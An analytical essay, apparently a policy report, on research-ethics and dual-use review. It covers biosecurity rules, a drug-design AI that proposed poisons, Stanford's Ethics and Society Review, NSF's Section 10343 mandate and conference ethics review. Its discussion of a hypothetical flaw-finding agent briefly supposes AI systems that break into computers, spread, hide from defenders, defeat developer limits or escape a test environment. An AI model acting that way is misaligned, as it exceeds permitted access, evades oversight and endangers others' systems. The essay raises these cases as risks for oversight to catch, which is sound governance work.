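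Rappert also explains why reviewers who notice a problem seldom act on it. They examine one paper at a time, and since most papers add only a little to earlier work, an author can usually argue that the dangerous knowledge is already public. Biologists know little about who might attempt an attack or what such people can do. Reviewers also tend to assume that research is beneficial but demand evidence that it is dangerous.

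The second reading seems somewhat more likely, at least as an account of how the reviews worked, but the papers they missed were not necessarily dangerous. Finding out would require rechecking a sample of work that nobody flagged. The 2026 policy makes this possible, because the federal review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' "not covered" statements each year. Publishing the results would give the first systematic measure of how many cases researchers overlook. The audit would measure how well researchers apply the definition, but not whether the definition identifies the research that attackers would use.

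### A drug-design model that proposed poisons

Dual-use review developed around laboratory work, but in 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a case that needed only a computer. They worked for a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. A Swiss conference on new technologies and weapons control had invited the company to speak, so the team tested whether its software could propose toxic compounds as readily as useful ones, and found that it could. The researchers did not make any of the compounds, and they admitted that they had been naive about how others might misuse their field. Germany's Joint Committee later used the study for its mock consultation.

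No review body had to approve this experiment. It involved no human subjects or modified organisms, so neither an IRB nor a biosafety committee had to review it. The American dual-use rules of the time covered listed pathogens and biological toxins in federally funded laboratories, but here a company was working on chemicals in software. The 2026 policy would not cover the experiment either.

The danger of a computer-generated list of candidate poisons depends on how hard it is to turn the list into a weapon. Somebody would still have to work out how to make a compound, obtain the ingredients and find out whether the prediction was right. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) makes a similar point about biology, where a design has to become a physical molecule before anyone knows whether it works. If those steps stop most people, reviewers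 can wait to assess the laboratory work instead of reviewing the software. If AI also makes those steps easier, waiting until the laboratory stage becomes riskier.

### Rules for biological AI models

Sandbrink (2023) distinguishes two kinds of AI tool that raise this problem. Language models can explain existing knowledge to people who lack training, which lowers the barriers to misuse. Biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures, mainly help people who are already skilled do more. A reviewer would therefore need to ask different questions about each kind, starting with who could use it.

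In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) proposed that Congress extend dual-use oversight to computational research and to private companies, and develop standard tests for biological AI. The government's 2026 policy did not follow this approach. It applies when a researcher plans to create or modify a dangerous agent, even if the design came from a computer. It prohibits purely computational work only when the work involves a country, institution or person the government considers a security concern. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

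On November 5, 2026, the White House added a rule that anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The rule applies to suppliers and buyers, not to developers of AI models. DNA synthesis, where a design becomes a molecule, is a sensible place for a check because a supplier can compare an order with known dangers without predicting every use of a model. But the rule doesn't bind buyers without federal life-science money, and the government's standards agency has warned, according to the Congressional Research Service, that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools miss. A group including scientists and AI companies has asked Congress to make screening mandatory for everyone.

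Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is extending its dual-use reviews to computational projects on its own initiative. Jim Brase, who works there, told the National Academies workshop that the laboratory lacked the tools and policies to make such decisions consistently. He also said that a design model is hard to release in stages, since people either have access to it or don't. NSABB first advised publishing the H5N1 findings without the details needed to repeat the work, but that approach is hard to apply to a model that can generate such details itself.

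### What a list of AI experiments would catch

The American dual-use policies do not apply to the flaw-finding agent, because the project involves no biology. A government could write a similar list for AI, naming outcomes such as a system that can break into computers without human help, spread from machine to machine, hide from defenders or defeat the limits its developers set. Reviewers would then assess, as under the 2026 policy, whether a project seeks or achieves such an outcome or has a substantial risk of doing so, and how much damage could follow.

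The laboratory's agent would probably qualify, because an agent that can reliably find flaws may also be able to exploit them. Even if the team said it wanted only to find them, the word "achieves" would still matter. If the agent started breaking into test systems during training, the team would have to stop and report it within 24 hours. This duty is the part of biology's review system most worth copying for AI, because it does not require the team to foresee everything in its application.

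The ban would transfer badly, because the 2026 policy rests on the view that society can do without some experiments on pathogens, whereas defenders need to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Reviewers would have to allow the agent under conditions and decide how the team should publish. They have an advantage over NSABB, because security researchers customarily tell a program's maker about a flaw privately and publish it once the maker has had time to fix it. This practice deals with the flaws already found. Reviewers could also ask the laboratory to describe how well the agent performs without releasing it.

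A list works best for projects whose purpose is closely tied to the danger. It would miss a general model that was trained to write better code and also became good at breaking into computer systems, unless somebody tested for that ability. It would also miss the training method, which has no dangerous outcome of its own but makes every later model cheaper to train, including the ones on the list. The list could cover the face data set by adding the identification of strangers from photographs, but that entry would also cover a large amount of ordinary image recognition research.

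## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) covers the kind of project that American IRBs do not review. Since 2020, it has examined how proposed AI research might affect society, and researchers cannot receive certain grants until they have completed the review.

The idea for the review grew out of a failed grant application. Debra Satz, a Stanford philosopher, mentioned in an email to her fellow applicants that IRBs consider risks to human subjects but not to society. One of them, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein, recalls in Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that the remark stayed with him until he thought of tying a wider review to grant money. He took the plan to Margaret Levi, a political scientist with similar aims. They persuaded Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial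 Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI projects across the university, to try it on its grants.

### How a grant gets released

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) explains why the review takes place at the grant stage. Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, but researchers are always looking for funding, so a funder can set requirements for all of them. Checklists and office hours reach only the people who choose to use them. Grant applicants also usually have not settled on data, models or partners yet.

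Applicants file a statement of about a page with their proposal. They describe the risks to the society they are studying, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. For each risk, they name a principle that researchers in their field should follow and a design decision that puts it into practice. The ESR added the requirement for principles and design decisions after early applicants named risks and then used their space to argue that these were unlikely.

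HAI judges the proposals on academic merit and forwards only those it would like to fund. The ESR's chairs give each one to at least two panellists, one from a field close to the project and one with a different perspective. The first panel included an anthropologist, a historian, philosophers and computer scientists. Each panellist scores their concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very concerned) and writes comments. The researchers receive the comments without the panellists' names, and never see the scores. The chairs use the scores to pick the most worrying projects for discussion at a panel meeting.

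After the meeting, the ESR recommends some projects for funding at once and sends the others back to their researchers, who respond in writing and state any commitments they are making. The panellists read the responses and, if necessary, continue the exchange by email or in a meeting. According to Stanford's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks. The ESR then makes its recommendation and the researchers receive their funding.

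The ESR can recommend against funding as a last resort, but the funder makes the final decision. If the panel and a team cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides, according to Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the template for applicants. The ESR has no fixed standard for passing. Panellists weigh the risks against the possible benefits and look for a reasonable plan to reduce the risks, but Bernstein and colleagues concede that they have not worked out how much reduction is enough.

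### The first year

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised a risk that was not in the researchers' statement. Researchers wrote most often about unrepresentative data or participants, while panellists most often raised harm to particular groups, such as poorer people whom a new tool might shut out. But 18 of those 26 projects passed without a second round, so the researchers could do nothing about the new risk. Panellists suggested a way to reduce a risk in only six cases.

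Bernstein and colleagues later surveyed the seed-grant researchers and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their research, including 67% of those whose projects the panel had sent back. All respondents were willing to submit to the ESR again, though 37% of those whose projects had passed immediately would do so only if a funder required it.

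A later version of the study, published in the journal PNAS in December 2021 as *Ethics and society review*, gives the same percentages with margins of error. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure is 37% to 77%, so even if the people who answered were typical, the survey cannot show whether the ESR influenced most projects or a minority of them.

The interviews, with 16 researchers from 15 projects, are more informative. Four researchers could name a specific change they had made. One engineer said the panel's strong reaction had led the team to put privacy at the centre of a study of buildings and wellbeing. Six others had barely started their projects and expected the process to shape them. Five saw no effect on their design, and one had already collected the data that worried the panel.

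Some of the benefit came before the panellists read anything. One researcher said the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology because it did not want the panel to point out something obvious it had missed. If that is common, even a mediocre panel might be useful, as long as applicants expect it to read what they write.

These findings are all self-reported. Nobody recorded the researchers' habits before the ESR, and there was no comparable group of grant winners without it. A few people said they had applied to this programme because of the review, so the group probably leaned towards researchers who already cared about ethics. The survey also left out the six large grants, which had been through the most discussion. Researchers from outside the ESR's and HAI's faculty did the interviews, which reduces the risk of bias a little. Nobody has checked whether the projects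 did less harm as a result, and it is hard to see how anyone could have within a year.

The researchers' main complaint was that the panel raised issues without saying how much each one mattered. One medical researcher wanted help deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms, and did not get it. Another had doubts about letting the ESR refuse projects, since its members would suffer no consequences if a project they approved went wrong. Some engineers feared that worries about what a result might lead to would stop people from studying important questions.

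Bernstein and colleagues respond to the concern about academic freedom by noting that researchers can seek funding elsewhere. That is a fair reply, but it also means that a refusal may not stop the research.

### Stress sensors and AI tutors

In one seed project, researchers in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to measure people's stress at work noninvasively. In their statement, they acknowledged that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance, but said only that they would take privacy and users' control seriously. The panellists asked which design features would reduce the risk. After meeting with one of the ESR's chairs, the researchers described how they would protect data, but this did not cover what would happen once a company sold the sensors. They eventually promised to explain the design's privacy protections, and why these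 matter, in every paper from the project. The ESR accepted this and recommended funding.

The promise probably reduces the risk only slightly. An employer who wants to monitor staff can read the paper, leave out the protections and build the rest. The promise might help if a company copies the published design without much thought, because the protections would be included by default, or if customers or regulators came to expect them. A commitment to process all the data on the wearer's device would have helped more, because the sensor itself would keep the data from the employer, though someone else could still build a different sensor. The later template for applicants suggests both measures for sensing technology.

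The panel got firmer commitments from a team that was building AI tutors with one of the large grants. Panellists worried that schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room, to test them with diverse groups of students, and to work with experts on fairness in education. An outsider could check whether the team kept the first two commitments, because they concern the product and the experiments.

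### Five years of reviews

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals involving over 250 researchers and more than $67 million, according to a letter from the people who run the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). They record which risks come up in each project. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, loss of privacy in 45%, and harm from errors by the AI system in 34%.

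These figures measure how often people raised a risk, not how serious it was. They may also partly reflect the template, which lists common risks for applicants to consider. Biased data and misuse are on that list, so applicants will tend to mention them.

The list seems to help, judging by one case in the letter. A team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While working through the template's examples, they realised that somebody could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel urged them to do more because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the ESR, which then began developing a framework for reducing the misuse of AI in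 biomedicine.

The danger was much the same as with the drug-design software that proposed poisons, but here a review prompted the researchers to see it while they were still applying for money. Stanford HAI does not report what safeguards the team finally adopted, so the case is good evidence that the ESR can reveal a risk but weaker evidence that it can reduce one. The letter also does not include the number of projects that the ESR advised HAI not to fund.

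I have found little sign of a better test since the first year. The 2024 letter adds counts of risks but no new measure of the review's effect on projects. It is also unclear how far the model has spread. APLU (2024), an association of more than 230 public universities and related bodies, says that some large institutions have set up "ethics and society review" for fields such as AI, but names none. The Stanford Daily reports that, at Stanford, researchers outside the grant programme have asked the ESR for advice and a design course includes a mock review.

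The obstacle to reviewing more proposals is mostly labour. David Magnus, the bioethicist among the ESR's founders, pointed out that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or postdoctoral researchers could sort the proposals first, leaving faculty to review only about half, since many grants carry little risk to society.

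### The three sample projects at Stanford

The ESR would review the three sample projects only if the teams worked at Stanford and applied to a participating funder. It has no authority over company labs or Stanford groups funded by other sources.

The training method would fall within the review's remit. The applicants would have to name a harm, probably fraud by people who could not previously afford to build a model. In the first year, a team working on remote sensing, the analysis of images taken from satellites or aircraft, faced a similar question. It argued that authoritarian states already had the resources to build their own surveillance models. The panellists were not fully persuaded, but they let the project through without requiring a reply. The group with the training method could not use that argument, because its method helps people who lack resources. The panel would still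 struggle to find a useful commitment, because a paragraph about fraud in the published paper would not hinder a fraudster, and asking the group not to publish would defeat the purpose of the project.

Both reviews might miss risks to the people in the face data set. Applicants to the ESR are supposed to leave out risks to research participants, including the privacy of their data, because the IRB will deal with those, but an IRB would probably not review this data set. Panellists have not kept strictly to this division. In the first year they raised matters that belong to the IRB in six of the 35 seed projects, and in two they questioned the use of public data without the knowledge of the people who had produced it. The panel could certainly discuss police surveillance and stalking, because those harms come after release. It could then press the team to vet everyone who downloads the data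 set, and get that promise in writing before HAI paid out the grant.

For the flaw-finding agent, the panel would concentrate on attackers who might use the results, and could ask for the same publication limits as a dual-use reviewer would. The template assigns risks that arise during the research to the IRB and risks that arise afterwards to the ESR. An agent that escaped the test environment would do its damage during the research, but an IRB would find no human subject in the plan. Under this division, neither body would ask how well the environment is sealed, though a computer scientist on the panel might well ask anyway. One extra question on the form would close this gap. The division seems to be based on the assumption that anyone hurt during a study will be a participant, which was reasonable for most AI research in 2021 but no longer holds for agents that can break into other people's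 computers.

### Section 10343

Congress tried something similar nationally in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, a law on semiconductors and science funding. Section 10343 gave the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds science and engineering research, 24 months to change its application instructions so that proposals would have to cover ethical and societal considerations "where such considerations are applicable". The director would evaluate these considerations with input from the scientists who review proposals, and they would affect funding decisions "as deemed necessary by the Director".

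Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, applicants may either describe any readily foreseeable risks to society, including deliberate misuse of the results by others, and explain how they would reduce them, or state that no such risks are apparent. NSF must also write guidance on what counts as readily foreseeable and encourage grant holders to update their assessment in their annual reports.

NSF already judged proposals partly on their "broader impacts", meaning their benefits to society. The philosopher Adam Briggle had complained that this criterion treated every impact as good. David Guston, who directed a federally funded centre on nanotechnology and society, cites the complaint in *Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations”* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). He calls the new mandate historic because nobody had ever tried to build ethical and societal considerations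 into everything NSF funds.

The mandate is broad, but it could have little effect because applicants may state that no risks are apparent. The ESR's first applicants tended to play down the risks they had named, and the ESR had to insist on specific measures. An NSF applicant could submit a one-sentence statement, unless the agency demanded more.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) on August 27, 18 days after the deadline for changing its proposal instructions. It asked seven questions, including how to identify risks and balance them against benefits, and accepted answers until December 13. The ESR's organisers advised NSF to extend the broader impacts statement to cover harms and to add one or two reviewers who understood a project's social setting. They thought this would take less time than creating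 a separate process.

University and scientific associations were much less enthusiastic. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents research institutions, objected in its *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024) that NSF had not defined terms such as "security risk", which could mean a threat to the nation or a leak of participants' data. COGR called it an "impossible task" to predict what an unknown wrongdoer might do with basic research. It feared that another requirement would deter scientists from risky topics or drive them to private companies, which face fewer rules. It suggested that NSF require fuller assessments only in programmes it considers high-risk, and a standard declaration in the rest.

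APLU argued that NSF's reviewers are experts in their own subjects and cannot be expected to master social and ethical risks too. It suggested separate boards for risk, and pilot schemes before any general rule. *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act* (Seger, 2024) reports that FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, also wanted NSF to assess these matters outside merit review. FASEB (2024) also proposed training modules on ethical and social questions that NSF could require key staff on research grants to complete.

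COGR's objection about prediction is strong for work like the training method. It is weaker against the law as written, which covers only readily foreseeable risks, because some misuse is easy to foresee, as the toxicity team found. The objection about expertise supports the ESR's design, in which a separate panel reviews the ethics of only those proposals that have passed merit review. This is closer to what APLU and FASEB wanted than to what the ESR's organisers recommended to NSF.

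Little has come of this so far. NSF has archived its request for comments. Its main guide for applicants is still the 2024 edition, which it amended in *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) and again in January 2026. That edition implements a different section of the same act, on reporting money from foreign sources, according to *Summary of Changes to the PAPPG (NSF 24-1)*. NSF has also updated a grant programme for research on ethics to reflect the act's priorities, according to its *Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2)*. The same programme earlier helped fund the ESR.

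According to *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026), NSF released a draft replacement for the guide in June 2026 that would split its 26 chapters into topic-based guides and bring it into line with several executive orders. The agency's notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), mentions changes required by statute, which could include those in Section 10343. But NSF doesn't mention the section or risks to society in *Revisions to the NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance* (2026), its presentation explaining the draft to researchers. Comments closed on August 24, and NSF plans one more 30-day comment period before issuing the guide in early to mid fiscal year 2027. Any requirement it contains will come more than two years after Congress's deadline.

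## Ethics review at machine-learning conferences

Stanford's review covers grant applicants at one university. Conferences reach many more people, because most AI researchers, in companies as well as universities, publish there and have to satisfy volunteer peer reviewers. Conferences can therefore ask most of the field about harm, whether or not a project has human subjects, but they do so after the experiments are finished.

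### The proposal and the first attempt

The idea of using peer review to make computing researchers address the harms of their work dates from 2018, when a group of them complained that their field wrote almost entirely about benefits. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), the republished version of the proposal, compared this to doctors writing about a treatment and ignoring its side effects. It proposed that reviewers require papers and grant applications to consider all reasonable effects, good and bad, and support their claims with evidence. At first, a harm would count as reasonable to discuss if it was relevant to the work and widely covered in the media. Authors would also suggest technology or policy that might reduce the harm. For instance, someone who invented a new way to organise online piecework might call for minimum-wage laws that cover the workers.

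Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should publish papers even when the research was likely to do more harm than good. But they wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant applications for such research, since taxpayers would be paying for it. They also thought employers should hold a habit of choosing harmful projects against a researcher, as they already do with plagiarism.

They expected authors to object that nobody can foresee how others will use a technology. They answered that authors already make predictions whenever they claim a benefit, and that many harms are easy to see coming, such as the loss of driving jobs to autonomous vehicles. This is a good reply to one-sided optimism. It works less well for general methods, because most of the examples they give are technologies with an obvious use, and a better algorithm for training models isn't tied to a particular use.

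In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, outside the page limit. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the section did not apply to them. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes the official guidance as short and somewhat confusing. According to one page, a paper could not be rejected because of its statement alone, but according to another, the conference might reject papers on ethical grounds.

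Technical reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. The organisers sent only the 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed a problematic data set. Prunkl and colleagues, who report these figures, do not say whether ethics was the deciding reason for the four rejections.

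### What authors wrote

The statements were mostly brief. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected them from all 1,898 accepted papers and found an average length of 169 words. The longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis. The shortest read "Not applicable". About 10% of papers opted out in this way, with rates of 25% in theory, 24% in optimisation (the mathematics behind much of model training) and 2% in applied work.

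Authors also tended to emphasise the positive. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 words related to "positive" per statement and 3.6 related to "negative", though they call this a crude measure. They cite a survey of about 50 researchers in which most authors had spent less than two hours on the statement and only 16% had sought outside help.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and sorted them by theme. Efficiency was the most common main theme, appearing in 30%, ahead of bias (24%), privacy (19%), the environment (10%) and jobs (6%). Authors usually presented efficiency as a benefit without explaining whom it would help. Seventeen papers claimed to make technology available to more people, and most treated this as a good thing. One exception, a paper on image generation, pointed out that wider access also makes it easier to produce harmful deepfakes. Such misuse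 is the main worry about a cheaper training method, but authors mostly described the wider access that allows it as an advantage.

Ashurst and colleagues were somewhat encouraged. Even among theory papers, three-quarters attempted a statement, and this was the first year of a requirement that came with little guidance. They attributed much of the statements' weakness to incentives, because no statement had to meet any quality standard. Their data cannot show whether writing a statement led anyone to change a project, which would be the best reason for requiring one.

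In 2021 NeurIPS dropped its compulsory broader impact section. Authors instead reported on a checklist whether, among other things, they had discussed possible negative effects on society. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues found such discussions in only 33% of the accepted papers. They read 231 of the discussions closely. Only 26 proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five described a measure the papers' authors had already carried out.

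### From flag to decision

The ethics review that began as a side process in 2020 outlasted the compulsory statements and acquired written criteria. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) explained that the conference would consider the effect on society, such as whether a method could injure people or seriously damage the environment. It would also consider research practice, which mostly meant whether others could reproduce the work and how the authors had handled data about people.

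According to the NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers, technical reviewers read each paper with the conference's code of ethics in mind. If they flag a concern, the paper goes to ethics reviewers, volunteers who take up to five papers each. The ethics reviewers comment on the risks and suggest revisions, and the programme committee makes every decision on acceptance. It may reject a paper that grossly violates the code, but this is rare, and in past cases the organisers gave the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit. The main ethics review period in 2026 ran from July 6 to July 20, with a second period for late requests.

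This mildness is deliberate. The 2021 chairs called their reviews "educational, not prohibitive" (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*). They recruited 105 ethics reviewers, and technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Most of the problems were too small to block publication. The conference accepted eight papers on conditions, which all eight met. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final deadline. The separate track for data sets, which joined the process late, rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

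Whether a paper reached the ethics reviewers depended partly on chance. In 97% of cases only one technical reviewer had flagged the paper, and when two committees independently assessed the same papers in a consistency experiment, they rarely flagged the same ones. Some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them. Others failed to flag papers on face generation and surveillance, which the chairs found only through a late keyword search. When a paper had two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no ethical issue in roughly a third of cases and disagreed in about a quarter.

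### Counting the flags

The published totals for 2022 differ. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported 500 flagged papers, with 419 in the main track and 81 in the data sets track. NeurIPS (2023) reported 474 for the same year, with 362 and 112 in the respective tracks, and did not explain the difference.

The 2022 chairs confirmed ethical problems in 31 of the 81 flagged papers in the data sets track. They rated 25 of the problems serious and another four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. They did not publish the number of confirmed problems in the main track, though they reported that 103 of its flagged papers had no apparent problem. The number of papers that deserved attention, out of all 474 flagged, could therefore be higher than 31.

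In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions, down from 4.37%. In the data sets track the rate fell from 25% to 11% while submissions more than doubled. The chairs saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. It might equally mean that reviewers had become less inclined to flag papers, and only a check of unflagged papers could show which explanation is right. The number of main-track papers flagged for bias rose from 47 to 122, partly because the 2023 form required reviewers to name at least one area of concern. In 2022 they had left that field blank for 80 papers.

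Submissions to NeurIPS have since grown quickly, with 21,575 to the main track alone in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). That report has no figures on ethics review. The newest count of ethics flags comes from ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Its reviewers flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026).

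NAACL, a conference on language technology, also tried ethics review in 2021. Technical reviewers flagged about 150 papers. The chairs of its ethics committee, Emily Bender and Karën Fort, removed those flagged without a real concern and sent 113 to reviewers in 22 countries, making sure nobody assessed work from their own country. The ethics chairs then made recommendations on the 30 papers that the technical reviewers were not already likely to reject. According to NAACL (2021), they advised accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four. The programme chairs, who had the final say in the main track, imposed conditions on seven papers. Six met them, and the conference rejected the seventh.

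| Conference | Papers flagged | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 sent to advisers, of 9,467 submissions | 7 accepted on conditions, 4 rejected |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 of 1,967 | 7 accepted on conditions, 1 of them finally rejected |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 of 9,122 | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 of 10,858 | Ethics chairs advised conditions or rejection for 4 data set papers |
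| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | No figures |
| ICLR 2026 | 1,100 | No figures |

The table probably understates the effect of ethics review, because it leaves out papers that authors improved without a formal condition. Even so, a conference that receives thousands of papers seldom stops more than one or two for ethical reasons.

### The argument at NAACL

The people who ran NAACL's ethics review disagreed afterwards about whether a conference should conduct one. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, a presentation by the programme chairs (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021), gives their side. In their view, when authors had thought too little about the consequences of their work, a longer discussion in the paper was usually enough. They quote a typical letter, which asked the authors to explain how the technology might fail, whom the failures would hurt and what malicious uses regulators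 should know about. But some projects needed rethinking from the start, and by the time the conference reviewed them it was too late. The chairs wanted IRBs to deal with such questions when researchers design a project, since a board can spend weeks or months on a protocol and hear the researchers' explanations.

The ethics chairs replied that a board decides whether researchers should do the work, and a conference decides whether to publish it. The programme chairs thought these were essentially the same question.

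The programme chairs have a point about the treatment of research subjects. Some of the disputes at NAACL were about pay for annotators or the use of data in projects that a board had already approved, and the conference reviewers had heard less from the researchers than the board had. But the programme chairs also described IRBs as weighing costs and benefits to the general population, which overstates the narrow remit the Common Rule gives them. If conferences had left all ethics review to the existing boards, nobody would have reviewed most questions about effects on society. The programme chairs accepted that boards sometimes miss the implications of AI research, and thought the field should educate them. They also suggested that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the conference's parent organisation, could run a standing board for authors who have none.

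Both sides agreed that review comes too late for some problems. The ethics chairs pointed out that if researchers violated people's privacy when collecting data, adding a paragraph to the paper cannot fix that.

### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues also read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. The conference had accepted nearly all of these papers. The reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private, so the public ones may come from the easier cases.

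In about half of the reviews, reviewers asked the authors to identify or discuss an ethical issue, and in 26 they recommended a step towards reducing the harm. They asked authors to add something in 64 reviews and to remove something in only six. One of those six led to a definite change, when a team promised to replace 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn. In another, the reviewer suggested dropping an experiment that predicted how attractive people were.

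Authors who replied always agreed to at least some of the suggestions. But the organisers checked for the changes only in papers that had been conditionally accepted. For other papers, a promise in the discussion was enough.

Reviewers were gentler about harm that came from a whole line of research. In 14 reviews, they described the problem as one the paper shared with its field. One reviewer agreed that people could misuse a type of image generator, but thought the concern was not specific to the paper and should not prevent acceptance. Another called a paper a "very 'upstream' methodological contribution" and asked only for some discussion of possible uses. Authors made the same argument in their impact statements, writing that their method raised no issues beyond those already known for similar methods.

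This is fair to individual authors, who did not create the field's problems and could not solve them by withdrawing one paper. But the same argument applies to every paper in the field, so reviewers never reach a point where anyone has to act.

### Do authors change the research?

Ethics reviewers can see what authors promise, but not what happens after the conference rejects a paper. Nishi and colleagues followed rejected papers to find out. They chose ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, whereas NeurIPS and another large conference, ICML, publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

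Researchers collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews, and found 2,498 flagged papers, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or author list before resubmitting it, so matching titles alone would miss some resubmissions. The team searched a large index of academic work for similar titles, surnames and key terms, which produced 6,618 candidates. They kept the 601 best matches, read each pair and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

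For each pair of versions, the team located the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts, and assigned the new version to one of five categories. It recorded no observable change if the authors had left the matter alone, and a mainly rhetorical change if they had altered only their claims, limitations section or discussion of harms. The other three categories covered changes to procedures (including consent, oversight and access to data), to methods (including data, models and experimental design), or to both. If a reviewer had raised a privacy concern, for example, a new paragraph on privacy would count as rhetorical, but removing people's names from the data would count as a change to methods.

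| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 76 papers (17%), authors changed their methods or procedures, for example by adding safety tests, obtaining consent or IRB review, removing identifying details, or restricting access to the data.

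The team read the full review histories of 25 cases to see why most papers had not changed. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length while reviewers could still raise their scores, and made partial concessions that were missing from the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. In at least one case that reviewer scored the paper higher than the others did, so the authors had little reason to think that ethics had kept it from being accepted. In several cases authors treated the criticism as a misunderstanding of how their field worked.

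The team also invited the 25 papers' authors to interviews, and three accepted. One said that resubmissions were mostly similar to the originals, with extra tables and metrics, and that peer review existed "mostly to filter out papers". Another had cut a disputed part, rewritten the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for a further round of annotation. This researcher thought some of the criticisms were fair but that the main one was about presentation. The third had rewritten the introduction and summary but left the methods nearly unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip.

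Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that three interviews cannot show what authors in general think. They also note that their study misses projects abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of review. This gap could be large, because the team confirmed a later version for only about a quarter of the flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew, and nobody knows how many of the others were abandoned, or why. The study also excludes the 641 flagged papers that were accepted, although reviewers have the most influence over authors who still hope to be accepted.

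There are other reasons to be careful with the 17%. Judging by NeurIPS in 2021, many flags are mistaken, and authors are right to change nothing in response to those. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. In six of the 25 histories, the practice in question was already in place before the flag. A comparison with rejected papers that nobody flagged would have helped, and so would a figure for how often the four people who did the coding agreed. The study is good evidence that flagged papers usually keep the disputed methods when they come back, but much weaker evidence about whether flags improve research overall.

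### Three ways to make a flag count

Nishi and colleagues make three recommendations.

1. Authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially tell the new conference about any earlier ethics flag, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then look at the issue without passing on the earlier scores or reviews.
2. Conferences should hold an early ethics review, before researchers have collected their data and run their experiments, and require it of anyone who wants to submit a full paper later.
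3. Conferences should match reviewers more closely to the subject, because authors dismiss criticism from people who seem not to understand their work.

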